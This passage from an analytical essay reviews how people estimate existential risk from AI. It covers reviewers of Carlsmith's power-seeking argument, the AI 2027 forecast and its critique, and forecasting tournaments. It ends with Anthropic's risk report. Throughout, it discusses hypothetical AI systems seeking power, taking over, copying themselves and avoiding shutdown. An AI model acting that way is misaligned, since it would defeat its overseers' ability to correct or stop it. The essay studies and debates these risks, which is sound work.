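| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | The worst failures are somewhat easier to avoid |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Decision-makers have biases as well as incentives |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | People might hand power to AI voluntarily |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Many different developers would all have to avoid disaster |
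| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | AI may arrive soon and give no useful warning |
| Nate Soares | Above 77% | Society would respond incompetently |

The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is 2.75%, fairly close to Carlsmith's original 5%, but the mean is about 17% because a few reviewers gave very high figures. Some of the spread may come from misunderstanding, since the anonymous computer scientist seems to have read the last premise differently from everyone else.

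### Thorstad's doubts and Soares's alarm

Thorstad, a philosopher, reached his tiny total mainly by assigning low probabilities to two premises. He assigned 0.1% to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build, and 0.5% to the claim that the damage would grow into permanent loss of human power. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other four figures, his total would have been about 0.7%.

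Thorstad's main objection is that instrumental convergence conflates two claims. The first is that power would help an agent achieve its goals, which he accepts as almost trivial because it is true even of toddlers and toads. The second is that the agent would try to take power from humanity. He argues that this doesn't follow from the first, because an attempt also has drawbacks and may fail.

Garfinkel focused on the same weak point. In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he wrote that Carlsmith's third premise rested on two claims: that it is hard to give an AI roughly the right objectives, and that an AI with the wrong ones would probably favour taking power. He was sceptical of the second claim as Carlsmith had stated it.

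Several researchers have tried to prove that step mathematically. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that their theorems, including one by Soares and a co-author, fail to establish the version of instrumental convergence that the argument depends on. Tarsney (2025) was more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he built a formal model and found at least an element of truth in the claim, but thought that it might be of limited use for prediction.

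Carlsmith had already accepted part of this in the report. He thought training might remove many tendencies to seek power, and that systems that did seek it could well fail. He went further in a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observing that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. If a takeover would be difficult, the AI has to weigh the gains against the risk of failure, the calculation Thorstad says the argument leaves out.

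Even so, by Ord and colleagues' reasoning, a gap in the argument for power-seeking doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. It only means the reader should go back to the probability they held before reading the argument. Thorstad could answer that an extraordinary claim deserves a very low probability until someone supports it. Much of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about that starting probability.

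In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, called the report clear and well reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was much higher. He used three steps instead of six: an 85% chance that such systems are possible by 2070, a 95% chance that making them safe is much harder, and a 95% chance of catastrophe after that. The product is about 77%. He expected society to respond so badly that people would fail even if the technical problem were not very hard. He also thought only a narrow range of AI systems would be powerful enough to cause a frightening accident but weak enough for people to stop afterwards.

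Soares also objected to the six-part structure. People are reluctant to write 99%, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower final probability, a problem called the "multiple-stage fallacy". If someone gives 80% to each of six conditions, the chance of catastrophe is 26% (0.8⁶) when all six are necessary for catastrophe, but 74% when all six are necessary for survival. Soares thought the second kind of list was more natural, because humanity has to get many things right.

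Kokotajlo's review has the same problem. His figures for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Catastrophes that don't fit the six premises could account for part of the difference.

Carlsmith's report included a partial answer. He restated the argument with three premises, and again in terms of survival, and got about 5% each time. But he had chosen the new figures to be consistent with the old ones, and he admitted that the exercise did little to remove any bias. He also replied that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do need many conditions. The same point applies to Soares's three steps, where lowering both of his 95% figures to 70% would reduce his total to about 42%.

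### What the superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters may have joined in. They made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

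| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is possible | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe AI is much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Enormous damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

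The superforecasters thought Carlsmith's first three premises were more likely than he did, and the last three much less likely. Their medians multiply to 42% for the first three, compared with his 21%, and to 0.5% for the last three, compared with his 25%. They expected powerful AI that is hard to make safe, but thought people would usually contain the harm.

Their medians for all six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median overall estimate. It is harder to reconcile the 80% they gave to premise 1 with their 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The two definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differed enough to explain the gap.

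Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. He had not found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, he was unsure how far their skill extended to long-range questions, and he had already expected thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. He also saw the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics. But he recognised that if higher estimates from the superforecasters would have raised his confidence, lower ones had to reduce it at least a little. The outside reviewers still had ties to Carlsmith, since his employer had paid for both rounds of review.

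Careful readers of Carlsmith's argument gave widely different estimates, so the argument alone does not settle how likely the catastrophe is. Whatever the true risk is, at least seven of the twelve reviewers' estimates must be off by more than a factor of three. The median is not a safe guide either, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and another twelve might have produced a different median.

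The premises still helped locate the disagreement. Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agreed on the first premise, that such AI could exist by 2070, and both gave the last premise 98%, but they differed on every premise in between. Events can test the first premise soonest. Wallace gave it 10% and Aschenbrenner 25%, and progress since then has made both figures look too low. That progress has done much less to settle whether people would permanently lose control of such systems.

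### How AI 2027's timeline model worked

Two of the more worried reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, later worked on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and takes over the economy within a year or two. In one ending it kills everyone, and in the other, different government decisions prevent this. Kokotajlo was the lead author, and the writer Scott Alexander turned the scenario into a story. The team published five research appendices and code to support it. They said hundreds of people, including Bengio, had reviewed the text, although some saw only parts of it.

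titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined one appendix, the forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The blogger, a computational physicist who writes under that name, had planned to ignore the scenario until it spread so widely.

The simpler of the team's two methods started from "time horizons" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If a model has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters assumed a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

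The team gave about 40% probability to steady doubling, in which the horizon after t months is

H = 15 minutes × 2^(t/4.5)

They gave about another 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The model added a further speedup to either curve as AI began to help with AI research. The program ran many simulations with different inputs to produce a range of dates.

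### The faults titotal alleged

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever horizon it starts from. Starting from 15 minutes, it reaches ten working years of 2,000 hours each in about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it takes just under 45 months. With steady doubling, the shorter starting horizon would add more than 13 years. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the team's own simulation, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most common date was still in 2026.

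A curve that reaches infinity can still be a fair approximation for a few years, so the infinity alone does not refute it. titotal's stronger complaint was that the team had given little reason to choose this curve over others. There were only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

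titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was 3–30%.

The team preferred its second method, "benchmarks and gaps". This started with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and added time for the abilities still missing. The appendix showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Another graph, which the team had shared on social media, did not come from the model.

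titotal made mistakes as well. The critique first said that the write-up omitted the RE-Bench dates, and titotal apologised after finding them in a table. Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before publication, which did not catch this one.

### What the team conceded and disputed

Lifland replied on the day the critique appeared, speaking for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the shared graph misrepresented the model and that the write-up should have explained the RE-Bench dates. They dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. They also accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model, and paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewarded people for finding mistakes.

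They did not accept that the model was too poor to publish. Lifland thought acceleration was plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He defended using judgement where data were lacking, and called the forecast the "least bad" available. He first wrote that the critique would not move the team's median much, but later edited the reply to say that it might.

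By then Lifland had released a revised model with medians of 2029 and 2030. It still gave superhuman coders a 25–40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He had treated the rate of acceleration as uncertain instead of fixing it at 10%, but titotal thought most of the original objections still applied.

Other readers disagreed about what to do with a flawed forecast. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique but finds its demand for a match with past data excessive in places, and objects to the word "bad" in its title. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using such models anyway. It was written by a reader who had run the code and distrusted the curve but missed many other problems. In the comments on titotal's critique, Ben West asked which better model people should base decisions on. Gregory Lewis answered that they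 could consider many different models and give this one very little weight. titotal preferred plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

People can accept that advice without believing AI progress will be slow. It matters most to those who would make an irreversible choice, such as leaving a career, based on one forecast date.

### The newest forecasts and events so far

The team has since replaced the model. Its main milestone is now the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. Both forecasts moved slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written with their colleague Brendan Halstead.

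They now put most weight on "coding uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2, and he expected uplift minus one to double every five months. In the simple version of the method, an automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The wait is

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

That points to about spring 2028. The result depends on a starting value that is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because of who took part. Starting from 1.2 would add about a year.

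Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked figures that confirmed their views. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. If governments did slow development, the team could no longer check the forecasts directly against when events actually happened.

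The team also graded the original scenario and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. They thought the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The mid-2026 section was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects as predicted, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario described. The largest error was in how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, although the team suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure this. The team were grading their own work and left some older predictions out of the comparison, but specific predictions with dates are still much easier to grade than Carlsmith's six premises.

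The scenario has done better than many people expected in 2025, but this is not evidence that the original model was sound. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. If events match the story, they mostly support Kokotajlo's judgement. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the story, well before the December 2028 median that Lifland got from the original model. A late arrival would not vindicate titotal either, because titotal criticised the team's reasons and code and did not propose another date.

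### Invited and uninvited scrutiny

Open Philanthropy's reviewers and titotal had different reasons to read closely. The reviewers were asked by a major funder to assess its own employee's work, and some had professional ties to the field it funded. Some gave very low estimates and others very high ones, which suggests that this did not make them timid. titotal had no such tie, but set out to show that a popular forecast was weak and had no duty to give its merits equal attention.

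Timing made a larger difference. Carlsmith had labelled his report a draft, and reviews of it appeared over the next two years. *AI 2027* had hundreds of readers before publication, but its serious faults emerged only after the team had promoted it in interviews and talks. When titotal wrote the critique, the faulty graph was still on the website and a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views. Few of those viewers would ever see a long technical post or the reply beneath it.

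Later corrections also had trouble reaching readers. After news articles covered the new forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, corrected misunderstandings about how far their views had moved. Carlsmith put his revised estimate in the abstract of his report, where readers of the current version will see it.

The two checks also covered different parts of the argument. titotal could run about 300 lines of code and find errors that anyone else could reproduce, which Carlsmith's reviewers could not do with a philosophical argument. But titotal examined only the forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive, not whether a later, more powerful AI would kill everyone. Carlsmith's reviewers did address the step from powerful AI to catastrophe, and they disagreed most about that step.

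## A forecasting tournament on existential risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100, then tried to change one another's minds. The tournament took place before the 21 superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises, and it covered existential risk as a whole rather than one person's argument.

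The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research had identified the superforecasters, ran the tournament with the economist Ezra Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute. In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because forecasters must wait a long time to learn how accurate they were, and short-run events that can stand in for the long-run ones are hard to find.

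### How the tournament worked

Karger described the design in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction, so the organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

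Participants went through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to change its own.

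Participants had to give reasons as well as numbers, and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

The organisers could reward accuracy on short-run questions by waiting for the answers. For dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions were to what each group actually said. If careful thought brings people closer to the truth, then trying to find the true answer is a good way to predict what other careful people will say.

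People who score well this way also tend to be accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether the same holds for forecasts decades ahead. The method can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If all participants expect the others to say 3%, then predicting 3% scores best even if the true risk is 30%.

The tournament participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts were the least worried. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. Both figures are far below the medians for the full groups, though the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally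 good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so a high score may partly measure how well someone knows the other members.

### What the two groups predicted

| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
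| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from small groups of specialists in those subjects. Twenty-nine AI experts answered the question about extinction, and the tournament had about ten nuclear experts.

The last row is useful because astronomers have good data on asteroids. If experts exaggerated every danger, they should have given a higher figure there too. The groups disagreed where such data were lacking. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that their estimates reflected a general view of how fragile the world is, as well as views about each technology.

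A difference between 3% and 0.38% can change a practical conclusion. Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered diseases. He called the forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating that danger, but his results depended heavily on which group he believed. Karger advises running such a calculation with both groups' forecasts and being less confident if the answers differ.

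The groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risk, both gave AI the largest share.

All these percentages may depend on how the organisers asked for them. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI was 2%, between the medians of the tournament's two groups. It then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, roughly 600,000 times lower. When the institute later removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest figure still on it, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small.

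As of 2024, the institute had not repeated this test on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities, so their estimates would probably shift less, but even a much smaller shift would matter. For example, a hundredfold drop would turn an estimate of 0.38% into about one in 26,000.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The writer Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, explained the hope behind the tournament in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction should have led the two groups to converge on good answers, but in most categories they did not.

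AI extinction was one of the few questions on which forecasts moved. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high, down from 12 times. Karger did not put much weight on the change, which could also have come from news about AI at the time.

Some arguments were poor. Karger recalled experts citing Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and superforecasters answering that this was one random philosopher's opinion. In better arguments, people revised a forecast after somebody pointed out a fact they had missed.

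Several participants described the tournament in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another wanted video calls instead of comment threads. According to the same discussion, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

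Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many experts came from a community already concerned about existential risk. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers. The most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks.

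A different choice of experts might have given a different median. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

The Unjournal commissioned evaluations of the institute's long report on the tournament in 2024, and a version of the report later appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The Unjournal used an AI model to compare the versions. According to that comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the institute had not adopted several larger suggestions, including further statistical tests.

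### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people, much more time and a focus on AI risk alone. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about the risk, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

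The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had said.

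The Forecasting Research Institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

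The two groups' dates reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult even for advanced AI. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and expected something similar once AI became much more capable than people. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which sceptics tended to distrust. Carlsmith's argument is one of these, so a better version might not have persuaded the sceptics.

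The institute asked both sides to look for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research. They would also have revised their estimates if major powers went to war, since war could speed up investment in dangerous AI. Sceptics would have become more concerned if they saw AI seeking power in harmful ways or new lethal technologies being developed.

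One of the strongest cruxes for both sides was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If no such finding came by 2030, the concerned group would worry less. The sceptics gave the finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Their estimate if it didn't happen, x, follows from the rules of probability:

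0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x, so x ≈ 0.09%

A tenfold increase was therefore possible, but the sceptics expected their estimate to be almost the same at the end of the decade. The institute calculated from both groups' expectations that this crux would narrow a typical disagreement of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first comparison of the 2022 tournament's forecasts with actual events. By then 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including questions on AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* summarises the results.

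Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave in 2022 to what then happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

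On the olympiad question alone, the experts gave the actual result 3.7 times as much probability. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the questions are independent. They all depended on how fast language models improved, so much of that factor comes from counting the same mistake four times.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters, however, on two questions about climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Experts' forecasts were also further from the actual price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

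Across all the questions, experts working in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which such rules predict well. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

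The institute then divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their views on long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and these views were close to zero for all the risks it examined, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate quarter of forecasters in this tournament did not lean towards either high or low risk. This is the study's most important result for anyone who wants forecasters to judge claims about extinction, because the case for trusting superforecasters over other clever people is their record of being right. Finding the most accurate forecasters and adopting their estimate would not have helped a donor who cannot assess Carlsmith's argument. The superforecasters' 1% estimate for Carlsmith's catastrophe is an informed opinion from careful people, but their short-run record gives little reason to prefer it to an expert's figure.

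The result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Karger had expected an unclear result, because people who disagreed strongly about AI risk had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. An exponential curve and a flat line can look alike at first. If worried and unworried people make the same prediction for 2024, then events in 2024 can't show which group to believe about 2100.

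The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks also don't prove that they are right about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median probability of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. By their own account, faster progress should make superforecasters more worried, but their estimate would still be a sixth of the experts'.

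### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but in 2024 they used it as evidence that governments should ignore probability estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

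One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as a car insurer counts accidents, but no past event closely enough resembles losing control of superintelligent AI. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extending the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people fear.

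Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a trusted theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government, so forecasters are left with personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the forecasters' written reasons were speculation that anyone might offer, and pointed out how widely the numbers varied. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on a graph.

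Track records can't rescue these judgements, they argued, because scores hardly punish people who exaggerate rare events. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability, and G does too but never goes below ε = 1%. G will call a one-in-a-million danger 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε of events. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, F's expected advantage on those events is also of order ε. F's average advantage over all events is therefore of order ε². Chance variation in an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N), and for ε² to stand out from that, N must be of order

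1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million forecasts

The problem is real, but much of that huge number comes from the example's assumptions that F and G answer different questions and that few of the questions concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Karger and colleagues have begun experiments on forecasting low probabilities. One possible test is to ask about rare causes of death with known rates, such as lightning. Narayanan and Kapoor could still answer that skill at forecasting lightning deaths may not carry over to AI.

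They suspected that the published figures were too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. This explanation fits the tournament's experts better than its superforecasters, few of whom had been to an effective altruism meetup. The critics also objected to reciprocal scoring. Now that the 2022 medians are public, a participant in a future tournament can earn a good score by staying close to them, and the resulting agreement would look like confirmation. If they had to trust one group, the critics would choose the superforecasters because earlier research had found domain experts less accurate, but the 2025 study found no such difference.

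They concluded that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess is not one. They did not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to using forecasts of AI milestones in policy. They wanted governments to choose measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

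Aryeh Englander, a reader, replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. Englander thought that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, but someone who thinks that waiting could be fatal will not accept that principle.

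In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a former employee of the institute who had moved to the forecasting site Metaculus defended the use of numbers. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers, while a changing probability shows how people respond to news. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that people can usefully put numbers on an unusual event, though these forecasters had new evidence every week and learned the outcome within three months.

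A more sympathetic reply appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026. Its author, who is worried about AI, agreed that policy should normally rest on established science, because looser standards would also let in cranks. But scientific agreement can take decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, 94 years before the IPCC's first report. The author doubted there would be that much time with AI, but hoped that researchers could reach agreement faster by testing existing systems.

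### Newer forecasts of AI progress

Since the tournament, the institute has put more effort into the milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor accept as a proper subject for forecasting. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Outsiders have caught at least one error in the project, a problem with the framing of a question that involved predicting other people's judgements, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. titotal published a full explanation, and the institute revised its report.

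The panel's results from June 2026 suggest that superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it comes this century, a date of 2047. The median expert said 2050. In the 2022 tournament, which defined advanced AI differently, superforecasters had said 2060 and experts 2046.

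Superforecasters also expected faster progress on METR's time horizons. They predicted that AI would succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts predicted 2030 and the public 2037.

The 2022 forecasts of AI progress were much too cautious. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the four AI results that the institute checked in 2025, while experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters also expected spending on the largest AI experiment to reach $35 million by 2024, while experts expected about $65 million. In the 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger expected both figures to prove too low and the superforecasters' figure to be further off.

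These errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress, including those behind some of the low estimates of extinction risk. They are much weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of AI systems, because benchmark scores measure what AI can do, not what it will try to do.

The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

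## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Forecasters mostly have to judge the danger from AI using public information. The companies that build AI know far more about their own models, including how they trained them and what has gone wrong in testing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has begun publishing risk reports, using some of this evidence to argue how large the danger is. METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, has reviewed several of them. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, each METR review checks one company's argument, partly against evidence the public cannot see.

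### How a risk report makes its case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment that rests on eight numbered claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through them in order. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, severe misalignment it has missed that would show up in many situations, and severe misalignment it has missed that would show up only in particular ones. For each part, the expected harm is

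R = p × h × u

where p is the probability that the misalignment exists, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum of the three results.

Mowshowitz accepts the equation but calls it an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition and does not give the numbers. Anthropic fills it in with verbal ratings. It considers the expected harm from known misalignment low and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe, widespread misalignment. It is less confident that it has not missed severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Other claims cover how well safeguards would work and whether Anthropic has thought of the right dangers.

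These claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because it was unsure of its reasoning. The higher rating makes some allowance for the possibility that the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues included in a formula.

### The pilot of 2025

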